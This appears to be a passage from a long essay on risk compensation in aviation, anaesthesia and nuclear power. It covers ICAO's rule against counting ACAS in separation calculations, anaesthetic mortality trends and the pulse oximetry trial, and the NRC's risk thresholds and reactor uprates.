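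ICAO later applied the same principle to safety calculations. Its *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003) requires analysts to prove that traffic meets the target level of safety, and adds that ACAS "must not be invoked as a mitigating factor". The instruction to controllers is still in force. Cuba cited it in July 2025 in ICAO's *Entering Airspace That Requires ACAS II/TCAS 7.1 with Inoperative Equipment*, a proposal to make airlines report broken ACAS units to air traffic services.

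In *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), ICAO staff noted that people sometimes proposed to justify the cost of ACAS by reducing the separation between aircraft. They rejected the idea, arguing that the equipment's contribution to overall safety could justify the cost. Rohin Shah's argument in the 2024 exchange assumed that safety fields had not given risk compensation much thought, but this is a clear exception.

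The rule probably didn't begin as a theory of compensation, though. In 1989 ICAO was about to start an operational evaluation of ACAS, and nobody would have wanted to depend on an unproven device. In 2003 ICAO's stated reason was that separation and collision avoidance should each work when the other fails. Its technical experts even turned down extra data that might have reduced false alarms, because an error in the data could have defeated both protections at once. Neither reason depends on predicting anyone's behaviour, but the rule still prevents what the last row of the table describes.

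### Is the rule irrational?

The air traffic researcher Peter Brooker has objected that the policy slows safety improvements and is irrational. If ACAS prevents four out of five collisions, a calculation without it overstates the danger fivefold. Authorities may then reject a change that would save fuel and reduce delays, even though the actual risk would be well below the target.

The policy could also slow safety improvements, because an authority can't count a better collision-avoidance system towards its target. EUROCONTROL confirms that there is no equivalent target for how much risk collision avoidance must remove. ICAO's experts did draw up safety objectives for ACAS, including limits on the collisions it fails to prevent and those it causes. According to Carpenter, the experts set these objectives aside in 1993 because the results depended so much on how each airspace was run, and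 ACAS has never met them.

Carpenter, who worked on these studies at the British defence research company QinetiQ, defends the policy as a test in two steps:

1. Decide whether a proposed change is safe enough without ACAS.
2. If it is, check whether ACAS would still reduce the risk of collision in the new conditions. If it would not, switch it off there.

On this view, the rule also protects useful changes. Carpenter thinks it would be irrational to reject a clearly safe change just because the backup system works poorly with it. Brooker's complaint is about the opposite case, a change that is safe enough only with the backup, and the two steps don't resolve it.

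The better defence is that nobody knows precisely how well ACAS works. Analysts express its effect as a risk ratio, the risk with ACAS divided by the risk without it. Carpenter reports that studies have mostly put this ratio between 0.01 and 0.3, and that it varies between airspaces. In the table above, the planners assumed a ratio of 0.2. If the true ratio were 0.3, their closer spacing would produce 7.5 collisions per billion hours, 50% above the target. Collisions are so rare that it could take many years for anyone to notice the excess.

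The ratio also depends on pilots continuing to obey the alerts and on the equipment working. European rules generally let an airline fly for up to ten days with a broken unit. If normal spacing relied on ACAS, controllers would have to know which aircraft had broken units and keep other aircraft further away from them. Leaving ACAS out of the calculation avoids these problems but leaves some capacity unused. That seems reasonable when an error could kill hundreds of people, although it would be better if authorities also had a target for ACAS itself.

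### Exchanging other gains for capacity

The rule doesn't stop authorities from using up other safety gains. For decades aircraft above 29,000 feet flew 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the spacing used lower down, because altimeters are less accurate in thin air. As altimeters improved, the 2,000-foot spacing became safer. Europe used this gain to fit in more aircraft. On 24 January 2002 it cut the minimum between 29,000 and 41,000 feet to 1,000 feet (Raynaud and Arino 2006, *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM*), adding six cruising levels to the previous seven.

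This is risk compensation, done openly by organisations. But the authorities first had to show, without relying on ACAS, that the result would meet the target level of safety. The target therefore limits the calculated risk after the exchange. It doesn't guarantee that any of the original gain remains, since an authority whose risk starts well below the limit may let it rise to the limit.

EUROCONTROL published its safety case for the change in August 2001. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2002) argued that it had a basic flaw. At most, he wrote, it showed that the new spacing met the target for aircraft without ACAS, whereas most of the aircraft using that airspace had to carry it. EUROCONTROL had treated the omission as cautious, on the grounds that ACAS only reduces risk. Ladkin considered two meanings of this claim:

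- **ACAS reduces risk, or at least never raises it, in every situation.** If so, the safety case works. But Ladkin thought the collision over Germany was a counterexample, as was an incident involving four aircraft over Switzerland in September 2000.
- **ACAS reduces risk on average.** This could be true even if it sometimes causes a collision. But then someone has to list the kinds of situation, multiply the risk in each by how often it occurs, and add up the results. The safety case contained no such calculation.

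Suppose there would be ten collisions without ACAS, and ACAS prevents nine of them. If it also causes one new collision, the total falls to two. If it causes ten, the total rises to eleven. A safety case that ignores ACAS can't show which of these would happen. Ladkin claimed only that nobody had shown the new spacing was safe with ACAS in use, not that it was unsafe.

Ladkin's logic seems right, but the later evidence supports EUROCONTROL's conclusion. Carpenter disputed the Swiss example because he thought ACAS had worked exactly as it should in that series of encounters. Raynaud and Arino then replaced the earlier assumptions with radar recordings and flight data from after the change. Pilots responded to about 90% of the alerts, usually in nearly the way the designers had expected. In 2011 EUROCONTROL published a fivefold reduction in risk, which counts the collisions that ACAS might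 cause as well as those it prevents. This is roughly the sum Ladkin had asked for, although it is still a calculation and came years after the aircraft had moved closer together.

Regulators made a similar exchange when they let twin-engine airliners cross oceans. For decades, American rules generally required these aircraft to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 in 1988. Airlines could then use twin-engine aircraft instead of three- and four-engine ones on many ocean routes, which saved a lot of fuel.

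The reliability test became stricter as the distance grew. For flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, the engine type could have no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. For 180 minutes, the limit was 0.02. At that rate, the chance that one of two engines shuts down on a seven-hour flight is 2 × 7 × 0.00002, or 0.028%, and the chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.006%. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 60 million.

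Engine failures aren't always independent, because bad fuel or a repeated maintenance mistake can stop both engines. The rules therefore also restrict having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one visit. As with vertical spacing, regulators let airlines use up part of a safety gain but limited how much.

### What pilots do with safer equipment

These rules bind authorities and airlines, but pilots also respond to new equipment. The ACAS display shows nearby aircraft so that pilots can look for them out of the window, but some pilots began using it to make their own decisions about spacing. In an article by the aviation journalist Harry Hopkins, Carpenter complained that this undermined the system's role in avoiding collisions. ICAO's training guidance also warns that the display does not show another aircraft's direction accurately enough for pilots to turn away from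 it on that basis alone.

The habit also led to a proposal to increase capacity. Carpenter told Hopkins that ICAO had responded with the idea of a separate system that would let pilots take some responsibility for separation. Pilots had first adapted to a safety device, and ICAO then looked for a way to use that adaptation to handle more traffic. ICAO kept the proposed system apart from ACAS, and in 2003 it insisted that any such use of the display must not weaken collision avoidance.

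Cuba's 2025 paper suggests that pilots feel safer when ACAS is working, but it offers no measurements, and feeling safer need not make a pilot less careful. Autopilots give more reason for concern. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly when something goes wrong. This is more a loss of skill than a decision to accept risk, but it can also cancel part of a safety gain. It can't have cancelled most of airlines' overall safety gain, since the death rate kept falling as automation spread.

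The evidence from private flying is less reassuring. In 2010 the NTSB compared light single-engine aircraft with electronic cockpit displays to aircraft of the same types with conventional dials. The electronic displays gave pilots more information and should have made flying safer. Between 2002 and 2008, aircraft with them had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate.

That is what we would expect if the displays encouraged pilots to attempt more dangerous flights. The accidents in these aircraft were more likely to involve long trips and flights planned on instruments, which often means flying in cloud. But pilots who already planned such trips had more reason to buy the displays. Unlike the Munich taxi experiment, the NTSB's comparison did not use random assignment, which could have ruled this out.

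## Anaesthesia: better monitoring, sicker patients

Anaesthetists made surgery much safer in the second half of the twentieth century. Hospitals then operated on far more people, including many whom earlier doctors would have judged too ill. To the extent that safer anaesthesia prompted this, it is risk compensation. In France, where two national surveys allow a comparison, total deaths from anaesthesia still fell by about two thirds. It is also unclear whether the extra operations did net harm, because a patient refused surgery may die anyway.

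### How anaesthetists reduced the risk

Many anaesthetised patients cannot breathe unaided, so a loose tube or the wrong gas can kill them within minutes. In 1954 the American doctors Henry Beecher and Donald Todd published a survey of 599,548 anaesthetics given at ten hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They put the rate of anaesthetic deaths at about one in 2,700.

Counting deaths doesn't explain how accidents happen. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer, borrowed a method from aviation and asked anaesthetists at one teaching hospital to describe mistakes they had made or seen, including harmless ones. *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (Cooper, Newbower and colleagues, reprinted in 2002) collected 359 preventable incidents from 47 interviews, and 82% of them involved human error. The incidents included disconnected breathing tubes, accidental changes to the gas flow and mixed-up syringes. A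 follow-up, *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984), drew more than 1,000 incidents from 139 interviews and again found mostly human error. The interviews showed anaesthetists what to fix, but they can't give accident rates because people report only what they remember and are willing to admit.

Anaesthetists set up the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) in 1985. According to AORN (2005), the American association of operating-room nurses, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying malpractice claims for patterns of error the same year. Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum monitoring standards in 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use a continuous heart trace and an alarm for disconnected breathing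 tubes.

The rule about staying in the room also limits compensation. A hospital could offset the benefit of better alarms by having one anaesthetist cover two operating theatres at once, but the Harvard standards prohibited this. Like ICAO's rule on collision avoidance, the rule required only the view that somebody should be watching the patient, not a theory of compensation.

### How far did deaths fall?

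The largest attempt to measure the trend, *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012), pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. Most of the studies counted deaths during surgery and in the first day or two afterwards. The table gives deaths per million anaesthetics.

| Period | Due only to anaesthesia | Due partly to anaesthesia | From any cause |
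|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 650 | 10,603 |
| 1970s–80s | 52 | 323 | 4,533 |
| 1990s–2000s | 34 | 143 | 1,176 |

Deaths due only to anaesthesia fell by 85% between the first two periods, mostly before the Harvard standards existed, and by another 35% after that. The monitoring campaign of the 1980s therefore can't explain most of the fall in these deaths. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest that better training, drugs, antibiotics and intensive care may explain the early improvement, though they couldn't test this with their data. The campaign could have contributed more to the fall in deaths due partly to anaesthesia, which was slightly steeper in the later period.

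The trend was also much better in rich countries. In poorer ones, the rate of deaths due only to anaesthesia rose from 101 per million in the 1970s–80s to 141 in the 1990s–2000s, although deaths from any cause fell a lot.

Many people have claimed a bigger and more recent improvement. In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the US Institute of Medicine said that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 per 10,000 in the 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, checked this claim against 23 published death rates and found that the two rates were not comparable. The first covers patients in general. The only published rate close to the second, one in 200,200, covers only deaths of healthy patients during the operation that were caused solely by anaesthesia.

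Lagasse also had records of 184,472 anaesthetics from two American hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. Committees of anaesthetists at these networks had reviewed every death that occurred within two days of a procedure. Each row of the table applies a different definition to the same records.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any error by the anaesthetist contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
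| The anaesthetist's contribution was major | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Contribution was major and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,000 |
| The same, in healthier patients only | 1 | 1 in 127,000 |

Changing the definition makes anaesthesia look almost ten times safer even though no fewer patients die. Insurance data have a similar problem, because insurers record claims but not the number of anaesthetics given. APSF's *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* discusses a rate of 0.16 deaths per 10,000, based on 31 claims to a Massachusetts insurer between 1977 and 1984. The researcher had to estimate the number of anaesthetics to calculate that rate.

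Cooper and the anaesthetist David Gaba replied to Lagasse in an editorial, "No myth", which defended anaesthesia as a model for *addressing* patient safety. A field can deserve that description whatever its exact death rate. But evidence that uses consistent definitions would answer Lagasse's objection better, and the French surveys come close to providing it.

### Two French surveys

French researchers estimated anaesthetic deaths in 1978–82 and again in 1999. *La mortalité anesthésique en France* (Lienhart, Auroy and colleagues, 2007) compares the results. The first survey followed about 200,000 anaesthetics. For the second, anaesthetists reviewed a sample of 4,200 death certificates and interviewed the doctors involved. The two surveys used different methods but defined anaesthetic deaths in much the same way.

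| | 1978–82 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics a year | 3.6 million | 7.8 million |
| Deaths a year due only to anaesthesia | about 270 | 53 |
| Deaths a year due partly to anaesthesia | about 950 | 366 |
| All these deaths, per million anaesthetics | 339 | 54 |

Lienhart and colleagues say that the death rate fell tenfold and the number of deaths fivefold, but those figures are right only for deaths due entirely to anaesthesia. With partly attributable deaths included, the rate fell about sixfold and the number about threefold, from roughly 1,220 a year to 420. That is still a large fall, given that doctors were giving more than twice as many anaesthetics.

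Lienhart and colleagues also argue that the second survey was stricter. Its reviewers considered care before and after the operation as well as during it, and they had more professional standards to judge it against. Both changes would make them blame anaesthesia more often, so the real improvement may be larger than the surveys show.

More recent figures are mixed. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a 2016 study of one teaching hospital, reports that most studies from the previous decade found fewer than one anaesthetic death per 10,000, a half to a third of the rate in the 1980s. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* (2020) estimated that the rate fell from 1.75 to 0.67 per 10,000 after 1990, but the data were sparse and the change was not statistically significant. It also cites a worldwide review that found no clear fall in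 anaesthetic deaths after 1990, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled figures from 2012.

Even good national records can mislead. Australia's reported death rate rose from one in 79,509 anaesthetics in 1997–99 to one in 56,000 in 2000–02, but Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* denies that anaesthesia had become more dangerous. The evidence for a large long-term fall in the death rate is strong in rich countries and weak elsewhere, and precise figures for the current rate are not very reliable.

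### The pulse oximetry trial

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through the skin, usually of a finger, to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Before anaesthetists had it, they often had to rely on seeing a patient turn blue. Hospitals adopted it widely in the late 1980s, and many doctors credited it with saving lives.

Danish researchers then tested pulse oximetry by randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, in both the operating theatre and the recovery room. Moller and colleagues published the full results in 1993, but the title of an early summary, which Cooper co-wrote, had already given the main finding: *Pulse Oximetry does not reduce post-operative complications* (Johannessen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 1991).

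Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often as staff without them. They gave more oxygen and more of a drug that reverses the effect of opioids on breathing. Twelve patients with oximeters showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen, compared with 26 without. But 10% of the oximeter group had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and the same number of patients in each group died in hospital. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed this trial and four smaller ones, with 22,992 patients in all, and found no evidence that oximeters improve outcomes.

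Risk compensation could produce this result. In a questionnaire, 80% of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with an oximeter, and people who feel secure may watch less closely. But all the changes in care that the researchers recorded were towards more caution. The trial provides no direct evidence of compensation, though it can't rule out some, because the researchers did not measure how closely anaesthetists watched their patients by means other than the oximeter.

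The trial was also far too small to detect a reduction in anaesthetic deaths. At the French rate from 1978–82, about 3.5 patients in each half of the trial would have died wholly or partly because of anaesthesia. If oximeters prevented half of those deaths, the oximeter group would have had about two fewer, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Complications are a better test because they are common, and Pedersen and colleagues think the studies were large enough to detect a reduction. But many complications, such as infections, have little to do with a short lack of oxygen during surgery. Danish hospitals already had high standards of care, and Pedersen and colleagues note that oximeters might do more good where care is worse.

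The French surveys offer some indirect evidence that monitoring works. Around 1980, about 100 patients a year in France died because they stopped breathing while waking up from anaesthesia. This was the main cause of anaesthetic death among young and fairly healthy people. In 1994 the French government made oximeters compulsory, along with monitors for exhaled carbon dioxide, equipment checks and staffed recovery rooms. The 1999 survey found no such deaths. We can't separate the effect of oximeters from that of the other measures, and staffed recovery rooms may well have mattered more. But together the measures seem to have been effective, and any compensation by staff was too weak to bring these deaths back.

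### More operations and sicker patients

If hospitals compensated for safer anaesthesia, the clearest sign should be that they operated on sicker patients. Anaesthetists grade patients from ASA 1 (healthy) to ASA 5 (not expected to live without the operation), using a system that dates from 1941. Bainbridge and colleagues found that patients' grades worsened significantly over the decades, while death rates fell.

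This matters because the grades differ greatly in risk. About 560 per million ASA 1 patients died around the time of surgery, compared with 9,400 per million in ASA 3 and 274,000 per million in ASA 5. Suppose a hospital treats only ASA 1 and ASA 3 patients, and the share in ASA 3 rises from 5% to 10%. Its death rate rises by 44%, from about 1,000 to 1,440 per million, even if patients in each grade are as safe as before. The crude death rates that Bainbridge and colleagues pooled do not adjust for this, so they probably understate how much safer surgery became for any given patient.

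For *French Survey of Anesthesia in 1996*, Clergue, Auroy and colleagues (1999) asked every French hospital to record all its anaesthetics on three consecutive days, and 98% took part. The number of anaesthetics had grown by 120% since 1980. It had grown by 30% among healthy patients (ASA 1) but by 268% among those with severe systemic disease (ASA 3), and the number per person over 60 had almost tripled.

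Clergue and colleagues argue that one reason was safer anaesthesia, which had allowed surgeons to operate on older and sicker people. Gravenstein (2002), in *Safety in anesthesia*, similarly describes how doctors stopped thinking that some patients could not tolerate an anaesthetic and came to assume that it would be safe. But the population was also ageing, and surgeons had new operations to offer. Cataract surgery under anaesthesia grew sixfold, anaesthesia for endoscopies (examinations of the gut with a camera) grew fiftyfold, and the share of births with an epidural rose from 1.5% to 51%. Some of this growth would have happened without any improvement in safety.

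The death counts still limit how large the offset could have been. If safety improvements would have prevented all 1,220 of France's yearly anaesthetic deaths if hospitals had kept treating the same patients, the 420 that remained would be an offset share of 34%. If the improvements would have prevented fewer deaths, the share would be smaller. This limit assumes that safety improvements caused the whole fall in deaths, and it is nearer to half at the upper end of the uncertainty in the 1999 survey. It covers extra operations, sicker patients and hurried work together, because the count includes deaths from all three.

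The French death rates by age allow a rough estimate of the effect of older patients. The rate fell from 32 to 7 per million among people under 45, and from 871 to 87 among those over 45. Together with the overall rates, this implies that the over-45s went from about 37% of patients to 59%. With the old age mix, the later death rate would have been about 36 per million instead of 54. The shift towards older patients therefore raised the later death rate by about half, but offset only about 6% of the improvement per operation. The increase in the number of operations had a larger effect.

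### When more use is the purpose

Treating patients once judged too ill has the form of risk compensation, since doctors respond to greater safety by doing something more dangerous. But making such treatment possible may also have been the purpose of the safety improvement.

In an invented example, 100 frail patients have the same illness, and 30 of them will die without surgery. If surgery would kill 40, the surgeon rightly refuses to operate, so 30 die and none appears in the surgical statistics. Anaesthesia then improves until surgery would kill only 10. The surgeon operates on all 100, and surgical deaths rise from zero to 10 while total deaths fall from 30 to 10. Multiplying exposure by risk per use gives the wrong answer here because it counts the deaths surgery causes but not those it prevents.

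A driver who speeds up because of better brakes puts pedestrians at risk to arrive a few minutes earlier, so it makes sense to count the resulting deaths as a loss. In surgery, the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, which is often survival.

This defence doesn't cover every extra operation. A healthy person who has an anaesthetic for an endoscopy gains comfort, which may well be worth a tiny risk but doesn't save a life. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation also has a reason to operate on patients who won't benefit. The mortality studies count deaths from anaesthesia but didn't follow similar patients who were refused surgery, so they can't show how often this happened, or how many lives the extra use saved, which we would need to know to judge whether it was worthwhile.

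### Production pressure

Hurried work is harder to defend than treating sicker patients. Anaesthetists call the push to put output before safety "production pressure". It can lead them to skip checks or to go ahead with a patient who isn't ready. In a survey of Californian anaesthetists that Gaba and two colleagues published in 1994, about half said they had seen this pressure compromise a patient's safety.

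Lienhart and colleagues found that production pressure was prominent among the organisational factors behind the 1999 deaths in France, though they were still analysing these factors when they published. It is less clear whether safer anaesthesia caused any of this pressure, because hospitals want to treat more patients anyway and neither study compared schedules before and after a safety improvement.

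Anaesthetists may be less prone to complacency than most. *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* (Gaba, 2000) describes them as tending to be risk averse and interested in safety. An anaesthetic also cures nothing by itself, so a death from one is especially hard to justify. But anaesthetists don't fully control how hospitals use their work. By 2000 some anaesthesia had moved out of hospitals into doctors' offices, and Gaba, in *Strategies Offered for Data Collection and Analysis to Protect Patient Safety*, called for data on what happened there. The move, which better drugs and monitors probably helped make possible, took patients further from help if something went wrong.

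Anaesthetists mostly dealt with compensation informally. Leading anaesthetists wrote about production pressure, and their colleagues recorded how sick patients were, which made the change in patients visible. But anaesthetists don't seem to have estimated an offset share, or to have measured directly whether protection changes people's behaviour, as HIV researchers have. Clergue and colleagues presented the spread of surgery to sicker patients as an achievement. Even a formal risk model that Gaba helped to build, Paté-Cornell's *Patient risk in anesthesia*, covered only healthy patients, so it could not represent the main way hospitals used the safety gain, which was to operate on sicker patients.

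## Nuclear power: calculated accident risk and permitted increases

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for nuclear engineers to count them before and after a safety change, the way French researchers counted anaesthetic deaths. Engineers instead calculate how often a reactor's core is likely to overheat and melt. American regulators also use this calculation to decide how much extra risk an operator may take on, so they address risk compensation by organisations about as openly as aviation does. How far the total risk has fallen is much less certain.

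### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the frequency of accidents that have happened too rarely for their frequency to be calculated from past cases. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to go wrong for it to happen, and multiply the probabilities. The main result is the core-damage frequency, which is the expected number of times per year of operation that a reactor's fuel will overheat badly.

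The table shows an invented example. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling pumps still need electricity. If the grid connection fails, two diesel generators take over.

| What goes wrong | Chance | Frequency per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | once in 25 years | 0.04 |
| Both generators fail (5% each) | 0.25% | 0.0001 |
| Staff don't restore power in time | 10% | 0.00001 |
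| The containment building also fails early | 10% | 0.000001 |

This sequence damages the core 10 times per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A real assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

The second row assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a batch of bad fuel disables both 1% of the time, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and core damage becomes five times as likely. Shared causes like these are hard to estimate, and results for different plants can vary by a factor of 100. Some of that variation reflects real differences in safety systems and natural hazards, and some comes from differences in method.

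The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). His team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

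Two months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, so it improved the study's reputation. The NRC then required better training and control rooms and began to rely more on PRA. The power companies also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and pushes the weaker ones to improve.

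### Does the record match the calculations?

The table compares the 1975 estimate with rough historical rates. It leaves out several early or small accidents, such as the 1966 partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit.

| Basis | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 |
| United States: one accident in nearly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 |
| World: three accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 |
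| World: five damaged reactors in the same period | 1 in 4,000 |

The record looks several times worse than the calculation, but one American accident is weak evidence. By the usual 95% standard, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000. The three accidents worldwide narrow the range to between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 32,000, which still includes the 1975 estimate. A rate much lower than that estimate is hard to reconcile with three accidents. If the true average had been 1 in 50,000, the chance of three or more by now would have been under 1%.

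Researchers also disagree about what to count. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and rounded the rate to 1 in 5,000 reactor-years. They left out Three Mile Island because its containment held. One earthquake and tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

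Worldwide averages may also be a poor guide to a particular reactor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to events inside the plant that human error made worse, and Fukushima to an external event. It also notes that people in other countries commonly respond to an accident by saying they don't build their reactors that way. They may be right about the design, but each accident also exposed something engineers had underestimated, and the next one may too.

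### What improved

The better evidence of improvement comes from less serious events, which are frequent enough to show a trend. An emergency shutdown strains a plant's equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with such a shutdown, fell at American plants after Three Mile Island. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. The more serious malfunctions that the NRC classed as "significant events" also became much rarer.

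American reactors also ran more over the same period, going from less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. Running time therefore grew by roughly half, but emergency shutdowns per hour of running fell by much more than half, so the total number fell too. Much of the extra running came from the same improvement in reliability, since a reactor that breaks down less often produces more electricity.

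Industry analysts report that calculated core-damage frequencies also fell severalfold between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. This is weaker evidence, because an operator can lower the calculated frequency without changing the reactor, by replacing a cautious modelling assumption with a more realistic one. But the fall in shutdowns supports the reported decline, because each shutdown is a chance for an accident to start.

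### Allowing small increases in risk

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers operators who want to change a plant in a way that affects its licence and who use PRA to justify the change. The current version, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets these thresholds for a calculated increase in core-damage frequency:

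| Increase per million reactor-years | NRC response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

The thresholds are one-tenth as high for large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can take protective action. Both sets of thresholds derive from safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, under which nuclear power should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces.

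Suppose the operator in the earlier example wants to service each diesel generator for a week a year while the reactor runs. For those 14 days only one generator is available, so the chance of having no backup is 5% instead of 0.25%, and the risk of core damage from this cause is 20 times its normal level. Averaged over the year, this risk rises from 10 to 17.3 per million reactor-years. The increase of 7.3 falls in the middle row, so the NRC would consider the request if the plant's total risk is, say, 40 per million.

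Now suppose the operator first buys a portable generator that works 80% of the time when both diesels are unavailable.

| Situation | Core damage per million reactor-years, from this cause |
|---|---|
| Two diesels, no servicing while running | 10 |
| Portable generator added | 2 |
| Portable generator, and 14 days of servicing | 3.5 |

The servicing uses up 1.5 of the 8 points gained, an offset share of about 18%. The operator could increase servicing to about 77 days a year, which would bring the risk back to 10 and the offset share to 100%. The increase from 2 to 10 would still be in the middle row, so the thresholds alone wouldn't prevent it. Aviation's target levels of safety have the same weakness.

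Some of the NRC's other conditions make this harder. A change must leave several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC also wants the cumulative effect of changes tracked. Otherwise an operator could make ten changes that each add 0.9 per million, which keeps each one in the top row, but together add 9 per million. When operators bundle several changes into one request, they shouldn't offset a higher risk from a fairly common event, such as a burst steam-generator tube, with a lower risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake.

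The NRC also considered letting operators drop every measure that they didn't need to meet the legal minimum of "adequate protection", as long as the measure did little to reduce risk or its safety benefit didn't justify its cost. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the calculations are uncertain and engineers keep discovering new problems. As with ICAO's rule on collision avoidance, the policy limits risk compensation even though the reasons for it were different.

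A related proposal, the NRC's *Risk-Informing Rules on Large Break Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, would let operators make changes based on how rarely large pipes break. If new evidence showed that pipes break more often, operators would have to alter the plant or its operation to comply again. The rule that normally restricts the NRC from imposing new requirements on existing plants would not apply.

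### More power from the same reactor

Operators have used safety margins to produce more electricity. Since the 1970s the NRC has approved power increases, called "uprates", at most American reactors. An uprate can raise a reactor's output by up to about 20%, and together uprates have added about as much capacity as eight large new reactors.

The smallest kind of power increase is close to pure risk compensation. NRC rules once required operators to show that a reactor would be safe at 102% of its licensed power, in case their instruments were wrong by 2%. Better flow meters reduced this error to well under 1%, and in 2000 the NRC began letting operators use the difference to raise the reactor's power by up to about 1.7%. The more accurate meter would have made the plant slightly safer at the old power level, but the operator uses that gain to generate more electricity, so the highest power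 the reactor might actually reach stays about the same.

Larger uprates use margins elsewhere in the plant, often after the operator has replaced pumps or turbines. A reactor with 20% more power also produces about 20% more heat just after it shuts down, so staff have less time to restore cooling. If this raised their chance of failing to do so from 10% to 12% in the example above, core damage from that cause would rise from 10 to 12 events per million reactor-years. Operators usually justify uprates with conventional engineering analysis, so the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174 don't strictly limit them. For the largest uprates, NRC staff also examine the change in calculated risk.

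Servicing equipment while the reactor runs has a similar effect. According to the NRC's guide, plants with several layers of protection can take one safety system out of service for a short time. Operators can then shorten the refuelling shutdowns in which they used to do this work. But a reactor still carries some risk when it is shut down, because its fuel needs cooling, so moving work out of the shutdown can reduce the risk during shutdown while increasing the risk during operation.

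### Reactors sold to private owners

From the late 1990s many American states let electricity prices float, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sell power in competitive markets. Researchers found that these changes raised output by 10 percentage points. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

To test this, Hausman compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that utilities kept, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She found that safety had, if anything, improved. In an earlier version, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), she estimated that unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. These estimates are imprecise, but she could rule out more than a moderate increase.

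These are falls in the total number of events, even though output rose. If a reactor went from 80% of its maximum output to 90%, a 17% fall in the total would mean about 26% fewer events per unit of electricity.

In a summary of the work, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took better care of their reactors because an unplanned shutdown costs them a lot of revenue. A regulated utility could often pass this cost on to its customers. The new owners' incentive resembles that of the racing driver, who can't win after crashing. Pressure to produce more can improve safety if small failures interrupt production.

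Lei and Tsai (2019) weakened this result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. When they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, the effect of a sale became much smaller and less significant. It disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. This undermines the claim that private ownership made reactors safer, but it doesn't show that sales made them more dangerous, and the fear of a serious decline in everyday safety still looks wrong.

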